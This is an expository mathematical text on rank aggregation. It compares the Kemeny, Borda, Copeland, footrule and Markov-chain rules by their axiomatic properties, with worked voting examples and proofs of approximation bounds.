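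For full rankings, the Kemeny rule also satisfies merging consistency. By Young and Levenglick's theorem, it is the only rule that satisfies neutrality (equal treatment of items), merging consistency and a two-part Condorcet condition. If a majority prefers x to y, no output may place y directly above x. If x and y tie, swapping them in any output where they are adjacent must give a ranking that the rule also returns.

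The first step of the proof shows that the output can depend only on the margins of the pairwise contests. Take two profiles P and P′ with the same margins, and a third profile Q with the opposite margins. In P + Q every contest is tied, so neighbours can always change places and the rule returns every ranking. The same is true of P′ + Q. When all three profiles are merged, the rule must return f(P), because it returns every ranking for P′ + Q. It must also return f(P′), because it returns every ranking for P + Q. Therefore f(P) = f(P′).

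A profile can then be treated as a point whose coordinates are its margins. Because the rule satisfies merging consistency, the points where it returns a given ranking form a convex region, so flat boundaries separate the regions of different rankings. Young and Levenglick show that, in the boundary between two neighbouring regions, every pair on which the two rankings disagree has equal weight and the other pairs have none. The Kemeny rule has these same boundaries.

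Copeland and MC4 are not the Kemeny rule, so the theorem implies that each violates at least one of the three axioms. Both in fact violate two, because they fail the merging axiom and also return cba for the eleven voters, which places c directly above b although b beats c by 9 to 2.

Borda passes the merging test but differs from Kemeny in where it places an item that ties with every other. Young and Levenglick illustrate their condition with two voters, and the ballots abx and xab show the same thing. Both voters prefer a to b, while x ties with each of them. The Kemeny rule returns abx, axb and xab, so x can take any position. Borda gives a 3 points, x 2 and b 1, so it returns only axb. Borda counts a tie with every other item as evidence that the item is middling, whereas Kemeny counts it as no evidence about the item's place. Neither reading is obviously wrong, and the merging axiom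 does not favor either.

*Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters) describes a second theorem about Kemeny's rule, which Young published in 1988. It keeps merging consistency but replaces the Condorcet condition with two others. One is unanimity, and the other requires that deleting the first or last item in the output leaves the order of the rest unchanged.

Lederer and colleagues replace the Condorcet condition with one about proportions and obtain the Squared Kemeny rule, which minimises the sum of squared Kendall tau distances. It is the only neutral, merging consistent and continuous rule that, given two rankings, divides the pairs they disagree on in proportion to their weights. In their example, rankings of six hotels by price and by review score disagree on ten pairs. With 70% of the weight on price, Squared Kemeny agrees with the price ranking on seven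 of the ten, whereas Kemeny returns the price ranking itself. Both rules are merging consistent, although Kemeny follows the majority and Squared Kemeny averages.

In *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia study rules in which each ballot gives a score to every possible output ranking and the ranking with the highest total wins. Borda, Kemeny and footrule-optimal aggregation all have this form, with the negative of the distance as the score for footrule. Conitzer and colleagues prove that every such rule is merging consistent and continuous, and that a neutral rule has this form exactly when it is a maximum likelihood estimate under some noise model.

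They conjectured the converse, that every neutral, continuous and merging consistent rule scores whole rankings. Lederer and colleagues still reported it as a conjecture in 2024. The conjecture would be false without continuity. For example, one rule returns the most common ballot and breaks ties with Borda scores. If abc, bca and cba are each submitted once, it returns bca. If each is submitted a thousand times and one more voter submits abc, it returns abc. This rule is merging consistent, but no single scoring of rankings reproduces it for every number of voters.

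The theorems about Copeland do not cover merging. They start from the majority graph, and the majority graphs of two groups do not determine the majority graph of the merged group. Rubinstein (1980) showed that, for round-robin tournaments without draws, counting wins is the only ranking method that treats the players alike, rewards every additional win, and orders two players without regard to matches that involve neither. Henriet's theorem of 1985 allows draws. Truchon's *Aggregation of Rankings in Figure Skating* (2004) gives the three axioms of Henriet's theorem as neutrality, positive responsiveness and independence from reversals of cycles. Positive responsiveness means that if x is level with y and then does better against one opponent, with all else equal, x moves ahead of y. The third axiom requires the output to stay the same when all the arrows of a cycle change direction. Copeland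 satisfies it because an item on a cycle beats one neighbour and loses to the other both before and after the reversal.

In 1998, the International Skating Union adopted a version of Copeland that counted a draw as a full win. Truchon points out that this breaks positive responsiveness, since turning a draw into a win adds nothing to a skater's score.

MC4 violates the cycle axiom. For the three rankings abcde, bcdea and eabcd, the majority graph contains a cycle in which a beats c, c beats e and e beats a, and MC4 returns abecd. Reversing this cycle leaves each item's number of wins unchanged, but MC4 then returns abced, with stationary shares of 17/43 for a, 13/43 for b, 9/43 for c, 3/43 for e and 1/43 for d. MC4 also violates Rubinstein's third condition, because the order of c and e depends on how often a beats other items.

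*On the additivity of preference aggregation methods* (Csató, 2015) describes fair bets, a method for ranking tournament players with ratings that solve the balance equation behind MC4. Fair bets gives MC4 without restarts when applied to the majority graph and MC3 when applied to the numbers of votes. Slutzki and Volij characterised the method axiomatically in 2005.

### Whether merging should matter

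If two committees meet separately and reach the same ranking, it would be odd for them to reach a different one when they meet jointly with their opinions unchanged. The axiom rules this out. A rule that violates it also gives whoever divides the voters some influence over how a result looks, since the separate counts can produce the same ranking while the full count produces a different one.

The objection is that a list of tied outputs omits information contained in a majority cycle. Donald Saari, a mathematician who defends Borda, argues that equal numbers of abc, bca and cab ballots, as in group 1, are a perfect tie and should not change the verdict of the other voters. A supporter of majority rule can reply that four of the six voters in group 1 prefer c to a, which is a reason to put c above a. Adding group 1's ballots turns a's 3 to 2 lead over c in group 2 into a 6 to 5 defeat. On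 this view, Copeland lists abc for group 1 only because the cycle produces a tie, so group 1 never endorsed abc and the two groups did not really agree.

The reply fairly explains why Copeland ties on the merged voters, but it is not a strong defence of the result. The Kemeny rule also uses all three majorities, and it returns abc because that ranking overrules only the 6 to 5 majority. Copeland counts that majority the same as the 7 to 4 and 9 to 2 majorities. It fails to merge here because it ignores the margins, and majority rule does not require ignoring them.

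The objection is much stronger when the output is a winner. Young and Levenglick prove that no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner is merging consistent for winners. Group 1 shows this for three items. Any rule must elect at least one item there, and because the cycle is symmetrical, we can assume it elects a, possibly in a tie. Add three voters, two with acb and one with cab. Among these three, a is the Condorcet winner, so merging consistency requires a to win alone among all nine. But c beats both a and b by 5 to 4, so c is the Condorcet winner of the merged group. A rule that elects a would reject c because of a tie in a group where four of the six voters preferred c to a. Supporters of majority rule can reasonably give up the axiom here.

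If two groups of voters have the same Kemeny ranking, combining them preserves that ranking, but if they share only a winner, the combined group can have a different one. Group 2, with three ballots abc and two bca, has the Kemeny ranking abc. Ten other voters, four with acb, three with cba and three with bac, form a cycle in which a beats c and c beats b by 7 to 3, and b beats a by 6 to 4. The Kemeny rule overrules the narrowest majority and returns acb, so a is first in both groups. Among all fifteen voters, however, b beats both a and c by 8 to 7, a beats c by 10 to 5, and the Kemeny ranking is bac. The axiom for rankings does not apply because abc and acb are different rankings, so it gives little protection to a user who cares mainly about first place.

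Csató studies a stronger version, which requires for every pair of items that if x ranks at least as high as y in both groups, it also does so after merging. Kemeny violates this for the fifteen voters, ranking a above b in both groups but below b after merging. Borda satisfies it on complete ballots, because the point differences from the two groups add.

Csató argues that the pairwise version requires too much when data are incomplete. Together with two basic conditions, it implies a form of independence in which comparisons between other items cannot affect the order of x and y. But if x has met only weak opponents and y only strong ones, the opponents' other results are evidence about x and y, and a rule should be able to use that evidence. Of the six methods he examines, only the plain score (wins minus losses) satisfies the pairwise version.

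Csató considers several ways to weaken the merging condition and recommends applying it only to pairs of data sets with the same comparison structure, where each pair of items is compared the same number of times in both sets. The least squares method, which chooses ratings whose differences best fit the results, satisfies this weaker condition, and so does a related method called generalized row sum with a suitable parameter. Fair bets behaves strangely under merging even when every pair of items has been compared equally often. Metasearch would seldom meet Csató's restriction, because search engines' lists overlap so little that two groups of engines would rarely compare the same pairs.

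### Voters who do better by staying home

Adding one voter to an electorate is the smallest case of merging two groups. The no-show paradox occurs when a voter gets a worse winner by casting a sincere ballot than by abstaining. A rule satisfies participation if this never happens. Borda satisfies it because points add across ballots, which is also why Borda behaves consistently when groups merge. If a new ballot changes the winner from x to y, that ballot gave y more points than x, so the new voter prefers y.

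Under Copeland, five voters are enough for the paradox if the rule breaks ties by a fixed list that starts with *c*. Suppose four voters submit *acb*, *acb*, *cba* and *bac*. Items *a* and *b* tie 2 to 2, *a* beats *c* by 3 to 1, and *c* beats *b* by 3 to 1, so *a* wins if a draw counts as half a point. If a fifth voter adds the ballot *bac*, then *b* beats *a* by 3 to 2, *a* beats *c* by 4 to 1, and *c* beats *b* by 3 to 2. Each item now has one win, so *c* wins on the tie-break. The fifth voter prefers *a* to *c* and would have done better by not voting. MC4 gives the same results if the walk moves only on strict majorities.

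In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that the no-show paradox affects every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, once there are at least four items and 25 voters. Felix Brandt, Christian Geist and Dominik Peters later lowered the number of voters to 12, using a program that solves logical constraints, and showed that with four items and at most 11 voters some such rule avoids the paradox. Truchon cites as an advantage of Borda that it satisfies both participation and merging for winners. No Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies both.

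Under the Kemeny rule, a sincere voter who takes part never gets a full ranking farther from their ballot in Kendall tau distance than the one they would have got by abstaining. Suppose a rule minimises a total cost summed over the ballots, and returns r without a certain voter and s with that voter. Then r costs no more than s without the voter, and s costs no more than r with the voter, so s costs no more than r on the voter's own ballot. For Kemeny, that cost is the Kendall tau distance. The same argument applies to footrule-optimal aggregation with the footrule distance, and to Borda with squared displacement. Moulin's theorem still applies to the item at the top of the Kemeny ranking. By taking part, a voter can get a ranking that agrees with their ballot on more pairs but puts a less preferred item first.

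## Majorities, added items and removed items

When three voters submit abc and two submit bca, as in group 2 above, a is the Condorcet winner but Borda puts b first. The two voters who prefer b place it two steps above a, while the three who prefer a place it only one step above b, so b gains four points on a and loses only three.

Borda therefore violates the Condorcet criterion, the requirement to put a Condorcet winner first. Copeland satisfies it because the winner has m − 1 wins and every other item has at least one defeat. The Kemeny rule satisfies it because moving the winner to the top of a ranking only moves it past items it beats, which lowers the total disagreement. MC4 satisfies it because the walk never leaves a Condorcet winner once it reaches one.

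### Rules that use only positions

Footrule-optimal aggregation can also fail to rank first an item that beats every other by a majority, even on some profiles where Borda succeeds. Take two ballots abc, three bac and two cab. Item a beats b by 4 to 3 and c by 5 to 2, and Borda returns abc with 9, 8 and 4 points. The ranking bac has the smallest total footrule distance to the ballots, 12, compared with 14 for abc. Five of the seven voters put a in second place, so the optimal assignment puts a there and b first.

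A cleverer use of the position table would not help. Compare these two profiles of five voters:

- abc, bca, cab, abc, bac
- acb, bac, cba, abc, bac

In both profiles, a and b each rank first twice, second twice and third once, while c ranks first once, second once and third three times. But a is the Condorcet winner of the first profile and b of the second, each beating both rivals three to two. Any rule that uses only the table of positions must return the same result for both profiles, so it violates the Condorcet criterion in at least one of them. Borda, footrule, the median and every other way of scoring positions are rules of this kind.

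Scoring rules do respect majorities that are large enough, and Prasad, Pareek and Ravikumar (2015) work out the threshold in *Distributional Rank Aggregation, and an Axiomatic Analysis*. Under Borda with m items, each voter who prefers y to x gives y at most m − 1 more points than x, while each voter who prefers x to y gives x at least one more point than y. Borda therefore always ranks x above y if more than a share 1 − 1/m of voters prefer x, which is two thirds for three items and 90% for ten. No scoring rule has a lower threshold. Under plurality rule, which counts only first places, no majority short of unanimity is enough.

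Borda also never ranks a Condorcet loser first. Such an item gets fewer than n/2 votes in each of its m − 1 contests, so its points fall below the average of n(m − 1)/2. Likewise, a Condorcet winner always scores above average and cannot come last. According to *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026), Fishburn and Gehrlein showed in 1976 that every other scoring rule elects a Condorcet loser in some profile.

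Footrule, by contrast, can rank a Condorcet loser first. Suppose five voters submit abc, three bca and three cba. Six of the eleven put a last, so a loses to both b and c by 6 to 5. The total footrule distance is 24 for abc, 26 for both bca and cba, and more for the other three rankings, so abc is the unique optimum.

### How often Borda misses the winner

William Gehrlein and Peter Fishburn calculated in 1978 how often scoring rules put the Condorcet winner first, given that one exists. With three items and a very large number of voters who each pick one of the six rankings at random, Borda does so 90.1% of the time and plurality rule about 76% of the time.

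The figure depends on how one draws the random profiles. Under the other common model, every possible division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely, and Borda's rate is 41/45, or 91.1%. The best scoring rule under this model gives 1 point for first place, about 0.37 for second, where Borda gives 0.5, and 0 for last, and its rate is about 92.5%. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) calculates that this rule and Borda both elect the Condorcet winner in 89.2% of the cases where there is one. Jill Van Newenhizen showed in 1992 that Borda is the scoring rule most likely to rank the Condorcet winner first for a certain family of distributions, but this model evidently does not belong to that family.

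In both models the voters share no common opinion, so neither predicts how often Borda would miss the Condorcet winner in a real electorate. But with random ballots, Borda misses the Condorcet winner in about one in ten cases where one exists, so the five-voter example is not a rare exception.

### Groups that beat everything else

The Condorcet criterion constrains only first place, and only when there is a Condorcet winner, which many profiles lack. Under the extended Condorcet criterion, if every item in a group beats every item outside it by majority, the whole group must rank above the rest. When there are no majority ties or cycles, the full ranking must therefore match the majority order.

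Truchon proves that Copeland satisfies the extended criterion. Each member of C beats every item outside C, and an outsider can beat only other outsiders, so an outsider always has fewer wins. The result for MC4 follows from Freund and Williamson's corollary about an item that beats everything another item beats and at least one more. The corollary applies to any member of C and any outsider, because the member beats every item the outsider beats and also the outsider itself.

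MC1, MC2 and MC3 all fail the criterion. Freund and Williamson use a profile with one cab ballot and many abc ballots. With 99 copies of abc, a and b both beat c by 99 to 1, so the criterion requires c to be last, but all three chains return acb. The walk spends most of its time at a and can leave only for c, because c is the only item that any ballot ranks above a. The walk reaches b only from c. Under MC3, the share of c is 101/99 times the share of b. MC3 can even miss a Condorcet winner. On the three abc and two bca ballots, a is the Condorcet winner, but the MC3 shares are 13/28 for b, 12/28 for a and 3/28 for c.

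Dwork and colleagues remark that the orderings produced by their chains need not satisfy the extended criterion. This is true of the first three chains, but MC4 does satisfy it if the program either uses restarts or ranks the top group, deletes it and repeats. The corollary still holds with restarts because every item has the same extra inflow and the same extra outflow. A program that does neither violates the criterion, as in the three-way tie below c on the 21-voter profile.

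In competitions with many entrants, the extended criterion settles most of the ranking. Truchon applied it to the women's figure skating short programme at the 2002 Olympics, which had 27 skaters. The majorities split them into 20 groups, with every skater in a group beating every skater in the groups below. Eighteen groups were single skaters, one was a cycle of six and one a cycle of three. Truchon proves that ranking each group separately by the Kemeny rule and joining the results gives a Kemeny ranking of the whole field. The search therefore covers 720 orders for the group of six and 6 for the group of three, instead of 27!, or about 10²⁸, for the whole field.

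The criterion does not constrain the order of items within a cycle, so rules that satisfy it can differ sharply there. Truchon gives a profile in which the majorities form a cycle through all six skaters. Copeland ranks A first, B and C equal second, D and E equal fourth and F last. The Kemeny ranking, EABCDF, puts E first. Cycles are common in this sport, and Truchon found 19 in the data of 30 Olympic competitions, counting those that contain tied contests.

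### Repairing a ranking

Local Kemenization, the finishing pass of Dwork and colleagues, makes any ranking satisfy the extended criterion. The example below applies it to the eleven ballots above, for which footrule returned abc, with the Condorcet loser a on top.

1. The new list starts with a.
2. Item b enters below a. Six of eleven voters prefer b, so it moves up, and the list is ba.
3. Item c enters below a and passes it, again by 6 to 5. It then meets b, which eight voters prefer to c, and stops. The list is bca.

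The result is the majority order. In general, when a new item stops, it beats the item directly below it and does not beat the item directly above it, so no majority would reverse two neighbours in the finished list. If an outsider were above a member of the top group C, then at some point between the two positions an outsider would be directly above a member of C. This cannot happen, because a majority prefers the member.

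The pass reverses only pairs that a majority wants reversed. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for every d, it puts the first d items of the starting ranking in the same relative order as it would if applied to them alone. A search program can therefore repair the top 100 results and ignore the rest. Exactly one output ranking has these properties for a given starting ranking and set of ballots. In their web experiments, the pass reduced the distance to the input lists by about 1% to 3%.

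A ranking can satisfy the criterion and still be far from a Kemeny ranking. Suppose one list ranks a above b, another ranks b above c, and a thousand lists rank c above a. The ranking abc passes the neighbour test, since each item beats the next, but it contradicts a thousand lists, while cab contradicts only one.

Borda can also be made to satisfy the Condorcet criterion by applying it repeatedly. Baldwin's rule removes the item with the lowest Borda score, recomputes the scores on the remaining items, and repeats. Nanson's rule removes all items with average scores or below in each round. Neither rule can remove a Condorcet winner, because its score is always above average. With three rankings abc and two bca, the average score is 5 points, so both rules remove c with its 2 points, and a then beats b by three to two. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) shows that, among repeated Borda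 rules that satisfy the Condorcet criterion, Baldwin's removes the fewest items per round and Nanson's the most. A rule that removed more could eliminate a Condorcet winner, because any item with an above-average score is the Condorcet winner in some profile with the same Borda scores.

### Deleting an item

Deleting c from the three abc and two bca ballots leaves three ab and two ba, and Borda now ranks a above b instead of b above a. No voter changed their order of a and b, and c was last in both Borda's original ranking and the majority order.

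Two conditions forbid this kind of reversal. Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives compares two sets of ballots on the same items, and the other condition compares the results before and after removing an item. For Borda the two are nearly equivalent here, because deleting c has the same effect on the relative scores of a and b as moving c to the bottom of every ballot.

Footrule can also reorder the remaining items when one is deleted. Given two rankings abc, three bac and two cab, it returns bac, but if c is deleted, a beats b by 4 to 3. MC4 does the same on the five-item profile abcde, bcdea, eabcd, where it returns abecd. Deleting a leaves bcde, bcde and ebcd, whose majorities have no cycle, and MC4 returns bcde. Item e falls from third of five to last of four because its only majority win was over a. Copeland ties d and e on the five items but ranks d above e once a is deleted.

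For Copeland, MC4 and the Kemeny rule, deleting an item can change the order of the remaining items only if there are cycles or ties. Otherwise all three return the majority order, and deleting an item does not change the majorities between the others. Borda and footrule can reverse a pair without any cycle, as in the examples with c. Dasgupta and Maskin (2019), in *Elections and Strategic Voting*, use this difference in a general argument for majority rule. They restrict the rankings that voters may hold and ask when a voting rule can be unanimous, decisive and independent of deleted losers while using only rankings and treating voters and candidates equally. Majority rule meets these conditions on every restricted set that excludes cycles. If any other rule meets them on some set, majority rule does too, and there is another set where majority rule meets them and the other rule does not.

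Arrow's theorem implies that no reasonable rule is fully independent on all profiles, but some rules satisfy a weaker condition called local independence. This is the deletion condition in Young's 1988 theorem, and it requires only that removing the first or last item of the output leaves the order of the other items unchanged. The Kemeny rule satisfies it. If x is first in a Kemeny ranking, the disagreement on pairs that include x does not depend on the order of the items below it, so those items must be in an order with the least disagreement among themselves. The same reasoning works for the last item. The examples above show that Borda, footrule and MC4 fail local independence, because the removed item was last for Borda and footrule (c) and first for MC4 (a). Truchon notes that Copeland fails it too.

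### Clones

In the three abc and two bca ballots, every voter ranks b and c next to each other. Items that are adjacent on every ballot are called clones. Without c, b loses to a by three votes to two. Adding c, which every voter ranks just below b, lets the two voters who prefer b place a two positions below b instead of one, and b then wins under Borda. A party can therefore gain under Borda by nominating several similar candidates.

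Under footrule, adding a clone of an item can lower that item's rank. If five voters rank abc, three bca and three cba, then b and c are clones. Without c, b beats a by 6 to 5. With c on the ballot, the six voters who rank a last split evenly over whether b or c comes first, and footrule puts a on top.

Adding a clone can also change the order of two other items. Copeland and MC4 rank a, b and c equally on the ballots abc, bca and cab, which form a cycle. Adding d directly below b on every ballot gives abdc, bdca and cabd. Item a now beats both b and its clone d, while c still beats only a. Copeland therefore puts a above c by two wins to one, and MC4 without restarts gives stationary probabilities of 40% for a, 30% for b, 20% for c and 10% for d.

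The Kemeny rule has the same weakness. Suppose five voters submit abc, six bca and four cab. The majorities form a cycle, with a over b by a margin of 3, b over c by 7, and c over a by 5. The Kemeny rule overrules the smallest margin and returns bca. If d, a copy of b, is added directly below b on every ballot, ranking b and d above a overrules two majorities with a total margin of 6. Overruling c over a instead gives a smaller total of 5, so the Kemeny ranking becomes abdc and b loses first place to a.

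### Maskin's weaker condition

The reversals under Borda occur because the rule counts the places between two items. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that a rule should be able to use this number. Maskin's proposed replacement for Arrow's condition requires a rule to order x and y the same way in two profiles if each voter ranks them in the same order in both, with the same number of items between them.

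The argument is that the position of a third item z is evidence of how strongly a voter prefers x to y. To an observer who knows nothing about the items, any three levels of satisfaction are equally likely to belong to them in any order. Suppose a voter prefers x to y and the levels are high, middle and low. The gap between x and y runs from high to low if z ranks between them, from high to middle if z ranks below both, and from middle to low if z ranks above both. The gap is therefore larger on average when z ranks between them. Under Arrow's condition, a rule cannot use this evidence.

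Maskin proves that Borda is the only continuous rule that accepts all profiles, treats voters and items equally, responds positively to gains in support, satisfies the new condition and meets a weak merging requirement. Under the merging requirement, if several groups return the same ranking without ties, its first item must also come first when the groups merge. Copeland and the Kemeny rule satisfy this requirement, so it is much weaker than merging consistency.

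Three types of ballot show where Borda's equal steps come from. On abc and cab, a stands one place above b, and on bca, b stands two places above a. If each type has a third of the voters, the profile is symmetrical, so a and b must tie. Under the new condition, their order depends only on the share of bca ballots, because the other two types both put a one place above b. If that share is below a third, a must lead, and if it is above, b must lead. One preference of two places therefore balances exactly two preferences of one place, as under Borda.

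The same ballots show that the other rules violate the condition. Changing cab to abc in the profile abc, bca, cab gives abc, abc, bca, and under the condition a and b should still tie. They do under Borda, with 4 points each, but Copeland, footrule, MC4 and the Kemeny rule all return abc.

The theorem assumes a continuum of voters, but later work has removed most doubts about its technical assumptions. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend it to a finite number of voters with an axiom that the result must not be too sensitive to small changes in the ballots. The merging requirement is unnecessary with more than three items. In that case, Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves that for finitely many voters, equal treatment and Maskin's condition leave only Borda, reversed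 Borda and a rule that ties everything.

The three-item case is an exception. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs other rules that satisfy Maskin's condition, equal treatment and positive responsiveness. One of them, which Maskin quotes, splits the voters into two camps when it compares x with y. Voters in the first camp rank x two places above y or one place below it, and voters in the second rank x one place above y or two places below it. The rule adds up Borda's point differences within each camp and multiplies each sum by a weight equal to 6 plus the camp's share of the electorate. It is close to Borda but not identical, and only the merging requirement excludes it.

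The case for Borda is weakest where it infers strength of preference from places on the ballot. This inference assumes an observer who cannot tell the items apart. When b and c are clones, c's position between b and a on two ballots is no evidence of how much those voters dislike a, and a party that enters c to widen the gap between b and a makes the assumption false. Maskin also claims that the condition rules out spoilers, but the definition behind this claim covers only a candidate who moves from the bottom of all the ballots to the top of some. In the clone example, c moves from the bottom to the middle, so the condition permits the result to change, and under Borda it changes from a to b.

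Maskin's condition therefore protects against one kind of irrelevant item but not another. It suits settings where the list of items is fixed before anyone knows the ballots, such as laboratory tests on a fixed set of genes. It is a poor fit for elections with open nomination, or for web search, where anyone can publish another page.

### Raising an item

Monotonicity requires that if some voters move x up and leave the order of the other items alone, x must not fall below any item it was above. Truchon proves it for Borda and Copeland. Under Borda, x gains points and the items it passes lose them. Under Copeland, x cannot lose wins and the other items cannot gain any. Each step up adds a Borda point, but it changes the Copeland scores only if it changes the result of a pairwise contest.

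If Kemeny ranks x first and x then moves up past another item on a ballot, x stays first. This is because every ranking with x on top now has one fewer disagreement with that ballot, and no ranking's disagreements can fall by more than one.

Footrule violates monotonicity. Suppose three voters submit abc, one bac, two cab and two cba. The unique footrule optimum is abc, with a total distance of 18. Now the two voters with cba raise a above b, so that their ballots read cab. The costs of each item in first, second and third place change as follows:

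| Item | Costs before | Costs after |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7, 5, 9 | 5, 3, 11 |
| b | 9, 3, 7 | 11, 5, 5 |
| c | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8 |

The ranking abc still has a total footrule distance of 18, but cab now has 16 and is the unique optimum. Two voters moved a up, and nobody changed the order of a and c or of b and c, yet a fell from first place to second behind c. The change reduced b's total distance from last place, and with b last, the overall total is smallest when c is first and a is second. Ordering the items by median position would avoid this defect. Truchon reports a theorem of Gilbert Bassett and Joseph Persky in which monotonicity is one of the two properties that single out the median rule.

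For MC4 the question is harder, because raising x changes the shares of all the items at once. By a standard fact about random walks, the ratio of z's share to x's share equals the average number of visits to z between one visit to x and the next. Suppose a rise turns x's defeat by y into a win. The walk then no longer moves from x to y, which removes some trips away from x. It also sometimes moves from y to x when it would have stayed at y, which ends other trips sooner. Neither change can increase the average number of visits to z between visits to x, so the ratio cannot rise for any z, and every item that was behind x stays behind it. The argument requires a walk that can reach every item, as restarts ensure, and it also works for MC3. Paolo Boldi, Alessandro Luongo and Sebastiano Vigna proved the corresponding result for PageRank in 2017. A new link to a page never lets a lower-ranked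 page overtake it. Tournament theorists call the items with the largest share the Markov set, as in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016). By this argument, a rise cannot remove an item from that set.

Baldwin's and Nanson's repairs of Borda lose monotonicity, because raising an item can change which rivals are eliminated early.

### The rules against the axioms

In the table, MC4 uses restarts or the repeated procedure, but its monotonicity entry assumes restarts. The Kemeny rule's monotonicity entry refers to first place.

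| Axiom | Borda | Copeland | Footrule | MC4 | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a Condorcet winner first | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Never puts a Condorcet loser first | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Extended Condorcet criterion | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Merging consistency for rankings | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Arrow's independence | no | no | no | no | no |
| Local independence | no | no | no | no | yes |
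| Independence of clones | no | no | no | no | no |
| Maskin's condition | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

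## Distance from the ranking with least total disagreement

The axioms show whether a rule can go against a majority, but not how much disagreement with the ballots this adds. Approximation factors measure that amount. The disagreement of a ranking is its total Kendall tau distance to the ballots, which the Kemeny rule minimizes. A rule has approximation factor α if, on every profile, its output has a total distance of at most α times the minimum. Peters proved that finding the minimum is NP-hard even for three voters, so no fast rule is likely to have a factor of exactly 1.

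On the ballots abcde, bcdea and eabcd, the Kemeny ranking abcde has a total disagreement of 8, because it matches one ballot and orders four pairs differently from each of the other two. Borda's baced and MC4's abecd each have a total of 10, or 1.25 times the minimum. The four rankings that minimize footrule distance are also the four that Copeland allows. Their totals are 8, 9, 9 and 10, so the result for either rule depends on how a program breaks ties.

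The worst cases are much further apart. The table gives the bounds derived below for complete ballots.

| Rule | The factor is at most | Some profiles force at least |
|---|---|---|
| Footrule-optimal | 2 | almost 2 |
| Copeland | 4 | almost 2 |
| Borda | 5 | almost 2 |
| MC4 without restarts | m | m/8 |
| MC1, MC2, MC3 | no bound | n/2, with only three items |

### Footrule

Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977 that the Kendall tau distance K and the footrule distance F between any two rankings satisfy

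K ≤ F ≤ 2K.

The right-hand bound holds because K swaps of neighbours turn one ranking into the other, and each swap moves two items by one place, so it changes the footrule distance by at most 2.

For the left-hand side, we assign each pair that the rankings order differently to one of its two items. Suppose x is above y in the first ranking and below it in the second. If x moves down at least as far as y's old place, we assign the pair to x. Otherwise, y moves up past x's new place, and we assign the pair to y. Different pairs assigned to the same item correspond to different places along its path, so no item has more pairs than the number of places it moves. The number of such pairs is therefore at most the total displacement.

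Swapping two neighbours gives F = 2K, the upper end of the inequality. Reversing a list of ten items gives K = 45 and F = 50, which is close to the lower end.

Dwork and colleagues used the inequality to bound footrule-optimal aggregation. Write K(r) and F(r) for the total distances from a ranking r to all the ballots, and let f be a footrule optimum and k a Kemeny ranking. Then

- K(f) ≤ F(f), by the left-hand side applied to each ballot;
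- F(f) ≤ F(k), because no ranking has a smaller total footrule distance than f;
- F(k) ≤ 2K(k), by the right-hand side.

Together these give K(f) ≤ 2K(k). On the five-item profile the bound is 16, and the worst of the four footrule optima has a total disagreement of 10.

The factor of 2 for footrule cannot be improved. Suppose ten voters rank ten items by submitting the ten rotations of one order: abcdefghij, bcdefghija and so on. Every item occupies every place once, so all rankings have the same total footrule distance, 330. The starting order has a total Kendall distance of 165, which is the minimum because a ranking's total Kendall distance is at least half its total footrule distance. The reverse order has a total Kendall distance of 285. If the ten ballots are repeated many times and one more voter submits the reverse order, footrule returns the reverse order, at about 1.73 times the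 minimum total Kendall distance. With m items, the ratio approaches (2m − 1)/(m + 1) as the ballots are repeated, and this limit tends to 2 as m grows. Borda also returns the reverse order, since the rotations give every item the same average position.

Simply choosing the ballot with the least total disagreement also guarantees a factor of 2, because the average total disagreement for n ballots is at most 2(1 − 1/n) times the minimum over all rankings. If k is a Kemeny ranking, the distance between two ballots is at most the sum of their distances to k, and adding this up over all pairs of different ballots gives the bound.

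### Borda

Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra proved in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking* that the total disagreement of Borda's ranking is at most five times the minimum. For ballots, the argument needs only the Diaconis–Graham inequality and one fact about sorting. Let A(x) be the average position of item x.

1. The total gap between a ranking r and the average positions, meaning the sum over items of |r(x) − A(x)|, is at most the average footrule distance from r to a ballot. By the right-hand side of the inequality, that is at most 2K(r)/n.
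2. Sorting by A(x) gives the ranking with the smallest total gap. Borda's ranking b therefore has no larger a gap than the Kemeny ranking k, and both gaps are at most 2K(k)/n.
3. Adding the two gaps shows that the footrule distance between b and k is at most 4K(k)/n, so their Kendall tau distance is too.
4. Moving from k to b adds at most this distance to the disagreement with each of the n ballots. So K(b) ≤ K(k) + 4K(k) = 5K(k).

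The paper also shows that the analysis cannot be improved, but its example is a sports tournament in which each pair of players meets once, not a set of ballots. The players stand in a long row of blocks, each with 2x + 1 players. Within a block, players nearer the front always win. Some players in the back half of each block also beat players in the front halves of the two blocks before it, and these upsets give players nearer the back of a block more wins. Ranking by wins then reverses every block. The original order has about x²/2 upsets per block, while the reversed one has those and about 2x² more, for a total five times as large.

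No set of rankings can produce such a tournament, because unanimous majorities never form a cycle. The example therefore does not show that Borda's factor reaches 5 on rankings, and the rotations above prove only that it is at least 2.

*What are the best systems?* (2022), which merges rankings of language-processing systems across tasks, gives the factor of 5 as one of four reasons for choosing Borda. This is the weakest of the four, because copying the best single ballot has a factor of 2. Borda's speed and its behaviour on noisy rankings are better reasons.

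### Copeland

Copeland and MC4 both tie the items when the majority graph is a cycle of three, and Freund and Williamson show how much total disagreement a bad tie-break can add. Suppose one voter submits acb, k voters submit bac and another k submit cba. Item b beats a by 2k to 1, a beats c by k + 1 to k, and c beats b by k + 1 to k. Each item has one win, and the MC4 walk spends a third of its time at each, so a program may return any order. If it returns abc, the total disagreement is 1 + k + 3k = 4k + 1. The order cba has the minimum, 2k + 2. The ratio is 41/22, or 1.86, for k = 10 and tends to 2 as k grows.

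This lower bound depends on ties being broken badly. A program that tried all the tied orders and kept the one with the least total disagreement would find a Kemeny ranking here. Adding a restart probability does not help MC4, because the walk remains symmetric.

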